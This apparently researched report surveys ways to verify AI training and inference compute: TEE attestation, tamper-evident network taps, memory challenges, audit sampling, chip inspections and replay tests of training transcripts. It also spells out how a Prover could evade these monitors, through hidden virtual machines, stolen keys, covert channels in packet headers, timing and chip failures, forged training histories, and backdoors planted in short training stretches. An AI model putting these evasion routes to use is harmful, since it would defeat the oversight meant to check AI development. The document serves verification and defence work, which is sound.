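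To turn attestation into a training log, the system also has to record what happens after startup. Petrie and Aarne describe work on this by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. Keys in the ordinary processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software present at startup, along with a temporary key for the session. The session key then signs any code or data that the machine loads later. An auditor with the code, data and signatures has evidence that this software ran on this data in this computer. For inference, Gloria Z suggests approving only software that records each run and the computing power it used, and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident public log. Users' messages could stay inside the protected machine.

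One advantage of this method is that companies already have a commercial reason to build it. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the smaller company Tinfoil have published designs for private AI services based on protected virtual machines. A customer's app checks the attestation before sending anything. Gloria Z points out that an auditor could run the same check on every machine a company uses.

The technology is not yet well suited to large training runs. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia had released only an early-access version, which worked on a single server with an AMD or Intel processor but not across several servers or with Nvidia's own Grace processors. A run on 10,000 chips takes 1,250 servers of eight chips each, so a Verifier could not have attested it as one job. Support has presumably improved, but in June 2026 Gloria Z still described the technology as less mature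 on AI chips than on ordinary processors, and listed the size of frontier models as a practical obstacle. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya expects Nvidia's plans to make encrypted traffic between chips more common.

Physical security is the more basic difficulty. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential mode would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The designers of TEEs mainly wanted to stop an untrustworthy system administrator from reading a customer's data, and relied on cameras and locked cages to keep intruders away from the hardware. In an audit, the possible attacker controls those cameras and cages, so it could attach a probe to the wires between processor and memory, or look for patterns in the encrypted data. Gloria Z calls the theft of keys by such means "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state. Some attacks need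 only software. Spectre makes a processor expose protected memory, and Plundervolt uses the controls for voltage and clock speed to cause errors that leak keys. Manufacturers can patch such flaws once someone reports them, but a patch does not restore confidence in records signed before it.

Rival states would also have to trust the manufacturers, which create the secret keys and vouch for them. Anyone with access to those keys could sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. Gloria Z names AMD, Intel and Nvidia as these manufacturers. All three are American, so a Chinese Verifier checking an American data center would depend on companies under its rival's jurisdiction.

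Even an unbroken TEE can give a misleading report. In its audit of WhatsApp's design, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed the danger of settings that the measurement leaves out. If an operator changes such a setting, the program may run quite differently while its measurement stays the same.

For an audit, the most important gap is that an attestation covers only one virtual machine. The software that divides a computer into virtual machines could start another one that reports nothing. Gloria Z considers a data center with 10,000 AI chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, whose operator hides 1 percent of its capacity this way. The hidden machines would reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days, which is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

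Petrie and Aarne think signed software records may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to attack its own hardware. For verification between states, they see these records as a stopgap to combine with tamper-evident seals, other sensors and the work of intelligence agencies.

### A network tap that each side can check

Cankaya and colleagues avoid having to trust AI chips by leaving them alone and recording what enters and leaves the data center. They reason that a secret job is of little use to the Prover if its results cannot get out.

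Traffic from outside normally arrives encrypted, and a gateway just inside the facility decrypts it. The proposed device sits behind that gateway, on the links that carry readable requests to the chips and answers back. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the Prover keeps the keys so that auditors can decrypt the traffic later.

Data cross the network in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the actual content, and headers with addresses and other technical details. An outgoing packet goes through three stages:

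1. **Cleaning.** The device overwrites any header fields that the sender was free to choose with random values from the parties' coin-flip protocol. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
2. **Hashing.** A processor hashes the payloads of a group of packets together.
3. **Reporting.** The hash travels to the Verifier over its own optical fiber.

Cleaning is necessary because headers and timing can carry messages that a hash of the payload would miss. For example, a customer's computer picks a port number for each connection, and it can send one secret bit by choosing 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 requests a second, this would send about 10 megabytes a day. Small variations in the gaps between packets could also encode secret bits.

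The number of packets each hash covers affects how much work an audit takes. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token of a model's answer. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the next. The Prover has to note this, because a challenge to that hash means reproducing exactly those 150 packets. Hashing every packet separately would keep each check small but produce an enormous number of hashes. A single hash for a month's traffic would take almost no space, but checking it would mean redoing the month's work.

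Cankaya would have the Prover turn such notes into a manifest listing which hashes belong to which files or answers. The manifest is only a claim, which the auditors test against the traffic when they open a challenged record.

The hash processor belongs to the Verifier, and the Prover has good reason to fear that it will leak secrets. The design therefore uses passive splitters, which are pieces of fused glass fiber that split light between two paths. They contain no electronics, and inspectors can examine them under a microscope. One splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the hash processor sends. The Prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that its hashes match the ones sent, so the Verifier's device cannot include any extra data.

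The Verifier's processor might still hide a message in the timing or shape of its light pulses. The hashes therefore pass through a device belonging to the Prover, which reads them and sends them on as fresh pulses at times it chooses. Because the Prover could then alter a hash on its way out, another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the Verifier's processor, which compares it with what it sent. Splitters also let both parties confirm that the headers contain the agreed random values. Each side relies on its own processors and on glass that both can inspect, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other.

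The design includes no procedure for the parties to follow when the comparisons disagree. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel for this case as an open problem.

Only hashes leave because the traffic itself contains customers' conversations and may contain the company's models. Like short log entries, very short texts are easy to guess from their hashes, because models choose from a vocabulary of only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month, enough to recover passages of up to about six tokens if each next token has 1,000 likely choices. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet. Hashing 100 packets together would remove the problem even with one token per packet.

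### What the tap can miss

Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* sums up the requirements as "only trust in physics and basic cryptography". That is true of the tap, but the wider system also depends on people guarding the building, because the tap's record is incomplete if the Prover can run even one unmonitored cable out.

Signals can also escape through radio waves, power lines or heat. In the working draft on the wider system, Cankaya proposes sensors, filters on the power supply, and jammers that drown out radio signals. These are meant to keep secret transmissions below about one kilobit per second, because blocking them completely is much harder. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a short result, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, would still get out at once.

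A Prover could also leak small amounts of data by cutting off an answer at a chosen point and blaming a broken chip. The position of the break would encode the message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from published failure rates that a cluster of 200,000 chips could send about a kilobit a day this way without looking unusually unreliable. They suggest monitoring the failure rate, or having the device add fake failures that outsiders could not tell from real ones.

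Hidden signals in AI models' outputs remain the largest unsolved leak through the tap. The tap also does little to stop the Prover from hiding instructions for a secret job in ordinary incoming requests, since users can type anything.

A tap at the edge of the data center would record training data coming in and finished weights going out, but not most of the evidence of the run, such as the gradients that chips exchange during training. To monitor training, Cankaya would either draw the boundary around the entire cluster or add taps on internal cables. Taps on the links to storage could show which datasets the chips read and when they saved checkpoints. Taps on the links between chips could only take random samples because the traffic is so heavy.

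Internal taps are also increasingly hard to use, because glass splitters work only on optical fiber and the chips within a rack increasingly communicate over copper. Copying a signal from copper takes active electronics and probably the help of whoever makes the switches or signal boosters. Tapping only the optical links between large groups of chips may miss too much. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its AI chips in one group, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place within such a group without sending data over the tapped links.

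### Cost, scale and the missing prototype

The running cost of the tap would come mainly from storage. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Chatbot services often wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which would produce 40 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a second. Storing a year of this traffic would take 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 a drive, the Prover would spend about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

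If the device hashed each packet separately, the Verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Hashing 150 packets together would reduce this to about 1.3 petabytes. Both estimates are deliberately pessimistic, because they ignore compression and assume that every token is sent separately.

The taps themselves look even cheaper. Cankaya's feasibility note estimates that a data center with 200,000 AI chips would exchange about 600 gigabits a second with the outside world when serving customers, and then allows for 100 times as much. For that much traffic, 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers would be enough, at a cost of $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. The cost estimate covers only parts, and the margin of 100 is a guess, since nobody has published what traffic crosses the edge of an AI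 data center. Internal taps would cost more, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the data center's total cost for the storage links and 0.2 to 1.5 percent for the optical links between chips.

Much of the technology exists. The German stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because European law requires reliable records of trading. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans headers at 100 gigabits a second, but its design relies on everyone trusting whoever runs it.

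The combined design, in which two hostile parties check each other's processors, does not yet exist as hardware. Cankaya and colleagues have a Python simulation that handles about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

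Some of this work has begun. *Network Traffic Hashing*, from the hardware firm Amodo, describes placing a hashing device behind a tap. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Amodo has also prototyped a related device that limits how fast a tray of chips can exchange data, which could block training while allowing inference. Progress on the rest looks slow. The project page of *Fides*, an open-source software test version of a tap for inference, cites Amodo's assessment of 17 engineering strands that taps and replay would need. Four were active, six had not started, and seven were not on track.

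### Challenging the memory

Network taps record only data in motion, so they can miss a secret job that sits in a machine's memory for weeks without sending anything. A memory challenge addresses this by having the verifier request data the machine should be holding and time the answer.

The Verifier might ask for a random piece of a model that the Prover says is loaded on a certain server. Ordinary memory returns data in roughly 0.1 microseconds, while even very fast disks take several. Fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. According to Cankaya, well-tuned equipment is precise enough to reveal this delay, although nobody has yet demonstrated it between two servers on a network.

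A Verifier can also test that a machine holds nothing else. The Verifier has the Prover fill the entire memory with random-looking data, then asks for the contents of random locations. If the Prover has kept a secret model in memory, some of the data will not fit, and the Verifier will eventually ask for a missing piece. The Prover might try to recalculate that piece when asked, so the data must be slow to recalculate.

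Amodo's *Memory Wipes* makes each value a hash of earlier values, so a cheat who had to recalculate a missing value would answer too late. Recalculating one takes at least 65,536 hashes. In Amodo's tests, an ordinary server processor calculated 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for an answer.

Filling memory this way takes far more calculation than simply writing to it. With the basic method, filling 130 gibibytes would take about 61 hours, because the machine computes some 2,000 values for each one it keeps. Amodo cut the time sharply by dividing the memory into smaller pieces. From benchmarks on Nvidia's H200, it estimates that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 would take 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's 15 terabytes of disks as well could take more than 24 hours. In testing, a drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about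 160 once its fast cache was full.

So far, Amodo has shown the complete procedure only on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. A data center is harder because every device that can exchange data has to be full at the same time. Otherwise the Prover can move a secret model from one machine to another during the test. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

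A successful wipe destroys the progress of any secret job on the wiped machines, unless the Prover has already smuggled a copy past the taps. It does not reveal what the chips did beforehand. Gloria Z suggests memory challenges for a similar purpose, to expose work that an attested virtual machine does not report.

The choice depends largely on who is checking whom. A national regulator could probably start with attested software, which runs on equipment that companies already buy. Rival states have more reason to pay for taps and guards, since neither would want to rely on the other's chipmakers.

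| Source of evidence | What it records | Trust required | Fit with existing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware snapshots | Pieces of a model's weights at random moments | The chip's manufacturer, its firmware, and inspectors who can spot tampering | By firmware update, if the chip has the right security features and the manufacturer cooperates |
| Attested software logs | The software and data that one protected machine loads | The manufacturer's design and secret keys, and the physical security of the machine | Works on recent processors and some AI chips; support for large clusters was lacking in April 2025 |
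| Network tap at the edge | All data entering and leaving by the monitored cables | Each side's own processors, glass splitters that both can inspect, and guards who prevent other ways out | Can be added without changing the chips, but exists only as a simulation |
| Memory challenges | Whether a machine holds the declared data, or nothing else | Accurate timing, and no faster route to hidden data | Needs special software and downtime; shown in full only on a very small computer |

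## How many records to challenge and how long to keep them

The Verifier can realistically replay only a sample of the logged records, and the sample's size determines which violations an audit is likely to catch. The Prover has to keep the data behind every record, since the audit seed could select any of them.

### What a random sample catches

Suppose a fraction q of the records is false. A record drawn at random is then genuine with probability 1 − q. Two draws both give genuine records with probability (1 − q)², and k draws do so with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

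1 − (1 − q)^k.

If 0.1 percent of the records are false and the Verifier makes 3,200 challenges, the chance that they all miss the false records is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, so the audit catches the Prover about 96 percent of the time. The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, the same 3,200 challenges work however much traffic the data center handles, as long as the same fraction of records is false. In the million-step run, 3,200 challenges require replaying 0.32 percent of the training.

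For a 95 percent chance of detection, k has to be about 3/q. That means 300 challenges if 1 percent of records are false and 3,000 if 0.1 percent are. If only one record in a million is false, the rule asks for three million challenges, which is more than the log contains. The result is absurd because the formula lets the Verifier draw the same record twice. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026), a paper on checking stored data, gives the exact probability when every draw is different:

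1 − (n − c choose s) / (n choose s),

where n is the number of records, c the number of false ones and s the number of challenges. "n choose s" is the number of ways to pick s records out of n. With a single false record, the expression reduces to s/n, so a 95 percent chance of catching one false record in a million takes 950,000 challenges.

| False records in a log of one million | Challenges for a 95% chance of finding one |
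|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 |
| 10 | 259,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | about 300 |

### Large violations and small ones

Sampling works well against a large secret training run because the run uses so much chip time. At full speed, an H100 takes about 116,000 days to perform 10^25 operations. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. If the Prover logs one record per chip per day and hides the run among them, 0.32 percent of the records will be false, and about 940 random challenges will have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Spreading the run over more chips or more months does not reduce the number of chip-days it uses. In a larger fleet, the run is harder to find, and with a million chips the Verifier would need about 9,400 challenges.

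The Verifier can also easily catch a Prover that secretly enlarges a declared run. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang consider a Prover that trains on α times as much data as it declared. A fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps then uses data missing from the committed dataset, so Q random checks catch the Prover with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Reaching 99 percent probability takes two checks if the Prover used ten times the declared data, seven if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10 percent more. Detecting extra training steps may not require sampling. If the chips exchange data over monitored cables at every step, the Verifier can count the exchanges and compare the total with the declared number of steps.

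A short stretch of forbidden training is much harder to find. Suppose the Prover trains on code for cyberattacks during 100 of the million steps and logs harmless data instead. The 3,200 challenges that almost always expose 1,000 false records would have only a 27 percent chance of finding at least one of these 100. A hundred steps add almost nothing to a model's general ability, but they may be enough to teach it one hidden behavior. An audit sized to enforce a compute limit could therefore be far too small to enforce a rule about training data.

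To look for small violations, the Verifier can run a test that takes little compute on every record and replay only the suspicious ones. Shavit calls for research on such tests. If a test takes a thousandth as much compute as replaying a step, the Verifier can test all million records with the compute needed for 1,000 replays. A scan of the logged data would find forbidden text that the Prover had logged truthfully, but it would not reveal that the Prover had trained on data other than what it logged.

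*Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* notes that a later audit can reveal more because corrupted records may have accumulated, but the corruption goes undetected in the meantime. Delaying an audit is riskier for AI training than for stored files, since a Prover can copy a forbidden model as soon as it exists.

### How many chips to inspect

If chips store hashes of their own weight snapshots, as in Shavit's scheme, inspectors have to sample chips as well as records. An inspection exposes a forbidden run only if the chip took part in the run and also took a snapshot during it. Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each period as

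s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T),

where

- s is the number of chips inspected per period
- p is the desired chance of catching the run
- H is the size of the run in operations
- a is the number of operations one chip can do per day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
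- T_m is the length of an inspection period in days.

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the compute projected for a 280-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. The Prover owns 100,000 H100s, and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1). The Verifier inspects chips every 30 days and wants a 90 percent chance of catching a run that lasts a year.

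1. An H100 does 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run needs 114,600 chip-days, or 314 chips for 365 days.
2. A randomly chosen chip is one of the 314 with probability 0.00314.
3. A chip in the run takes at least one snapshot in 30 days with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 0.95.
4. One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.00314 × 0.95, or 0.00298.
5. log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00298) is 771, the number of inspections needed over the year. Multiplying by 30/365 gives about 63 per period.

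If H is the legal limit, the formula covers only runs that reach twice that limit. Snapshots from the first H operations don't prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped there, so the run has to continue for another H operations. To catch runs at the limit itself, the Verifier has to set H to half the limit and make about twice as many inspections.

The Prover gains little by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. If it uses a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, each inspection is less likely to sample one of them, but there are ten times as many rounds of inspection before the run ends. Shavit finds that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection. Several companies could avoid detection more easily by contributing a few chips each, because an audit of any one of them would cover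 only a small part of the run. An international Verifier could respond by sampling all the world's chips as if they had a single owner.

In 2023, Shavit estimated how many inspectors that would take, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 operations. A 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

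The formula can be updated with recent chip counts. The research group Epoch AI measures AI chips in H100-equivalents, or the number of H100s with the same total computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that data centers with 12 million H100-equivalents account for about 27 percent of deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. That total is probably too high, because some of those data centers are still under construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

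The table below is a new calculation that uses these figures and keeps Shavit's other assumptions. It does not come from Shavit or Epoch AI. The larger run, of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is the size of the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights.

| Chips monitored, in H100-equivalents | Inspections a year for a run of 10^25 operations | Inspections a year for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations |
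|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025: 1.7 million | 13,000 (13 inspectors) | 3,400 (4 inspectors) |
| World, sold by end of 2025: 20 million | 153,000 (153 inspectors) | 40,000 (40 inspectors) |
| World, mid-2026, high estimate: 44 million | 336,000 (336 inspectors) | 88,000 (88 inspectors) |

Shavit's estimate has held up well, because ten million chips at three times the speed of an H100 are 30 million H100-equivalents, which lies between the two world totals. The inputs are rough, however, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The workload also grows with the stock of chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued and the threshold stayed at 10^25 operations, the number of inspectors needed would rise from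 336 to about 870 after one year and 2,300 after two. Raising the threshold along with the size of frontier runs would keep the number manageable, but smaller runs would then go unchecked, which matters because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

### How much detection is enough to deter

Deterrence usually takes fewer challenges than near-certain detection. A covert adversary stays honest as long as the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain, so a penalty of twenty times the gain requires a detection chance just above 5 percent. If 0.1 percent of records are false, that takes 52 challenges instead of 3,200. In Shavit's example, 18 chip inspections a year could replace 771. If only one of a million records is false, deterrence takes 50,000 challenges instead of 950,000, which is still 5 percent of the original computation.

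Falsifying fewer records may also bring a smaller gain. Suppose the 20-to-1 ratio holds for a Prover that falsifies 1,000 records to hide stolen computing time. Falsifying 100 records would hide a tenth as much time, so the same penalty would be 200 times the gain. The audit would then need only a 0.5 percent chance of detection, which again takes about 50 challenges. The argument fails when falsifying a few records brings most of the benefit, as when the Prover plants a hidden behavior in a short stretch of training. If the gain is as large as the penalty, even a 100 percent chance of detection will not deter the Prover.

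The estimate of the penalty has to allow for deliberate false records being excused as hardware errors. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a chip silently returns a wrong number about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. They expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Spread over 100,000 training steps, these could make up to 0.1 to 1 percent of the records wrong in an honest run. Hardware errors may therefore be as common as the deliberate false records that a sample of 3,200 is meant to catch. If investigators blame hardware for half of all deliberate false records, the chance of punishment is half the chance of detection, and the Verifier needs about twice as many challenges to deter the same cheat.

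### How long to keep the data, and how much of it

A challenge works only while the Prover can still produce the preimage, so this kind of audit cannot uncover a violation after the data are deleted. Cankaya and colleagues would require the Prover to keep everything that went into a hash for as long as the agreement requires. In Shavit's scheme, the Prover keeps its training transcripts at least until the Verifier has inspected them. Neither proposal gives a number of years. The period has to cover the longest allowed gap between a record and its challenge, plus time to investigate a mismatch.

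For inference, most of the pessimistic estimate of €22.5 million for a year's traffic came from the formatting around each token. Keeping the records for five years at that rate would cost about €112 million. But Cankaya and colleagues note that the Prover could probably rebuild the formatting from the tokens and a set of rules. Each token could then be stored as a three-byte number, which is enough to identify one of 200,000 tokens, instead of as 200 bytes of formatted data. This would cut a year's storage from 1,260 petabytes to about 19. The Prover would also have to keep any unpredictable details, such as the time of each answer, because the rebuilt data must match the hash exactly.

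Training records are bulkier because every step changes all the weights. A snapshot of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of its 405 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the Prover keep a rolling window of recent snapshots. A window of 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which they estimate would cost about $50,000 a year to store for a run with a $100 million budget. But a run of 100,000 steps on 16,384 H100s would take about a minute per step at 40 percent of the chips' top speed, so the window would cover only a little over an hour and a half of training. A challenge issued months later would need another source of data.

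The Prover could keep a checkpoint of every step. To rerun an update, it needs the optimizer's running tallies as well as the weights. The common optimizer Adam keeps two four-byte tallies for each weight, which brings a full checkpoint to about 4 terabytes. All 100,000 steps would take 405 petabytes. Storing them would cost $250 million a year on the fast storage priced for the rolling window, more than the training itself. Plain hard drives would cost about €7.2 million at the price Cankaya and colleagues use.

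Alternatively, the Prover could keep a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and regenerate the rest on demand. The checkpoints would fit on 15 hard drives costing €7,500. The Prover would also have to store the order of the data, the random seeds, and the details of the software and number formats. If the rerun is not bit-exact, the regenerated data won't match the logged hashes, and an honest Prover will fail the challenge. Regenerating the last step before the next checkpoint would take about 16 hours on the original 16,384 chips, so the deadline for answering has to allow for that.

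Sparse checkpoints also make the computation needed to find false steps depend on where those steps fall. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 steps are false, and checkpoints divide the run into 100 equal intervals. If the false steps are scattered at random, about 63 intervals contain at least one, and replaying three intervals gives a 95 percent chance of finding one. This takes 3,000 steps of computation, about the same as checking single steps from a full archive. If the false steps all fall within one interval, the Verifier has to replay 95 intervals, or 95 percent of the run, for the same chance. With a full archive, checking about 2,950 single steps would still be enough. Keeping fewer checkpoints therefore saves storage but requires much more computation when the violation is a single altered stretch of data.

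| For a 405-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps | Keep every step | Keep every 1,000th step |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 405 petabytes | 0.4 petabytes |
| Hard drives | €7.2 million | €7,500 |
| Steps rerun to answer one challenge | 1 | About 500 on average |
| Steps rerun for a 95% chance of finding 100 scattered false steps | About 2,950 | About 3,000 |
| Steps rerun for a 95% chance of finding 100 false steps in one interval | About 2,950 | About 95,000 |

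### Why missing data must count as a failure

All these probabilities assume that a challenge to a false record exposes it. If disk failure were an accepted excuse, the Prover could delete only the data behind its false records and blame a failed disk when challenged on them, which would reduce the chance of detection to zero. The fraction q therefore has to include every record the Prover cannot produce or regenerate by the deadline.

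Research on cloud storage uses the same standard. In a scheme called provable data possession, a customer challenges random blocks of a stored file to check that the server still has them. *Audita* (2019) requires that nobody can feasibly compute a valid answer without the challenged blocks.

Allowing no lost records would penalize the Prover for honest accidents, but allowing some would be easy to exploit. If an agreement excused the loss of one record in a thousand, a Prover could hide 1,000 false steps in a million. The Prover can protect itself with backup copies or with error-correcting codes, which add enough redundant data to rebuild a lost block from the others. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) describes proofs of retrievability, which combine such codes with random checks to show that the whole file can still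 be recovered. A server would have to delete many blocks to make the file unrecoverable, and random checks easily detect large losses. The Verifier could run these checks regularly from the day the Prover commits to the log, to detect a loss before either side knows which records the audit will select.

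## Replaying sampled stretches of training and catching false histories

Once the Prover has produced the data behind a challenged record, the Verifier must check whether the declared training leads from one checkpoint to the next. The direct way is to run that stretch of training again. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, worked out how to do this for two commercial problems. In one, a company wants to show that it trained a model someone has stolen. In the other, a model's owner distributes parts of a training run to computers it doesn't trust.

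### Rerunning one segment

The trainer keeps a training transcript with a checkpoint after every k steps, and adds hashes of the examples used in each step. To check one segment of k steps, the Verifier does the following:

1. It loads the logged weights W_t.
2. It confirms that the data for the next k steps match their hashes.
3. It reruns the k steps with the logged settings, which gives the weights W′_(t+k).
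4. It accepts the segment if distance(W′_(t+k), W_(t+k)) ≤ δ.

The distance is a single number that measures how far apart the two sets of weights are. Honest reruns rarely match exactly because of rounding differences, so the tolerance δ has to be above zero. The right tolerance depends on the hardware, the model, the data and k, and the parties have to measure it in advance. Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few ordinary updates.

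In each pass through the training data, the Verifier checks the Q segments in which the weights moved furthest, rather than a random sample, because honest updates tend to be small and a forger who has skipped work is more likely to leave large jumps. If a pass has 1,000 steps and the Verifier checks two segments of ten steps, it reruns 2 percent of the training. It may still need much of the dataset over many passes, because each pass shuffles the examples. After 50 passes, it would have needed about 64 percent.

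Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible training history takes at least as much computation as training the model. Later researchers nevertheless forged records that passed the check. Part of the problem is that the check's distance measure reduces millions or billions of weights to one number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can therefore lie within the same tolerance.

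### Reproducing a result without having done the work

Baker and colleagues distinguish two properties of a declaration. It is faithful if running the declared work produces the claimed result, and unique if, in practice, nobody could have made a faithful declaration without doing that work.

Rerunning segments tests only faithfulness, not uniqueness. In a trivial example from Shavit, a Prover asked to explain a set of weights could say that they are the random starting values of a run that had not begun. The Verifier would have no steps to rerun, so no rerun could fail. To establish uniqueness, the Verifier needs further constraints that are easy for an honest run to meet but hard for a false history.

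The same distinction applies to other workloads. A Verifier can rerun a sample of a chatbot's requests, or a stretch of a physics simulation between two saved states. In each case, it also has to ask whether the Prover could have got the logged result some other way.

### Testing which data a model learned from

Checking compliance with a rule about training data requires more than evidence that someone did enough computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a Proof-of-Training-Data as a procedure that accepts a true account of the data with high probability and rejects a false one with high probability. It should withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computing power, whereas Proof-of-Learning has to withstand only forgers who use less computation than the original training. Choi and colleagues could not prove that their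 procedure meets this standard, and instead tested it against known kinds of false record.

Their tests are cheap enough to run on every segment, and they rely on a habit of neural networks. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than similar text it has never seen. For an example d and weights W, the degree of memorization is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

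where loss measures prediction error and held-out data are examples kept out of training. The tests use the jump in M from one checkpoint to the next. The jump is usually largest at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing d. M then declines gradually.

To test the declared order of the data, the Verifier takes some examples from a segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median example in the whole dataset. If the declared order is false, about half should exceed the median. If 70 out of 100 do, the chance of getting at least that many from a random selection is about one in 25,000, so the checkpoint fits the declared data far better than expected by chance.

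A similar count gives an upper bound on how much data the Prover skipped. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10 percent of them should fall in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. If 4 percent of a segment's declared examples do, the Prover skipped at most about 0.04/0.10, or 40 percent, of the declared examples. The true share may be much smaller, so a high bound is a reason to rerun the segment but does not prove a violation.

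Neither count can reveal extra data, because the Verifier doesn't know which examples to test. But extra training moves the weights further, so the Verifier also looks for segments where the weights changed by an unusually large amount.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and simulated several false records.

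| False record | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Two different runs presented as one | A jump in the weights at the join, and no memory of the data declared before it |
| Artificial checkpoints in place of real ones | No sign that the model had just learned the declared data |
| 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data skipped | A higher estimate of skipped data than in honest segments, even at 5 percent |
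| 50 percent more data of the same kind, or 5 percent more of another kind, added to a segment | An unusually large weight change; the memorization test missed even the 50 percent addition |

The procedure requires little computation. For each segment, the Verifier calculates losses on four samples, each equal to 1 percent of the segment's data. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same example, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × 1/3, or about 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original training. Rerunning suspicious segments requires additional computation.

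None of the tests would detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. Choi and colleagues accept that they cannot yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers). Random sampling also tends to miss such short stretches of forbidden training, so combining the two methods does not solve the problem.

It is also unclear how well the memorization effect holds in other models. Choi and colleagues looked for it in the Pythia language models, whose developer published the exact order of the training data. Near the end of training, when updates become very small, the effect was faint in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, but still clear in the version with a billion. That is encouraging for larger models, though a billion weights is small by current standards and all the experiments used text.

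### A Prover that knows the true history

An audit of AI chips faces a stronger opponent than the thief in Jia and colleagues' ownership dispute. The Prover did the real training, so it has a complete, genuine transcript to alter. It may also be willing to spend more on the false history than on the run, if a state would pay double to train a forbidden model undetected. Shavit calls catching such a Prover Proof-of-Training-Transcript, and it requires checking the settings as well as the data.

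Shavit calls a procedure J-efficient if the Verifier can finish it within time J, and F-hard if no forger can reliably pass it in less than time F. The Verifier wants a small J and a large F. If J were 1 percent of the original training time and F were ten times the training time, for example, audits would be quick and a reliable forgery would take at least as long as ten training runs. Shavit left the search for a provably secure procedure to future work, and two years later Baker and colleagues still described the available methods as heuristic.

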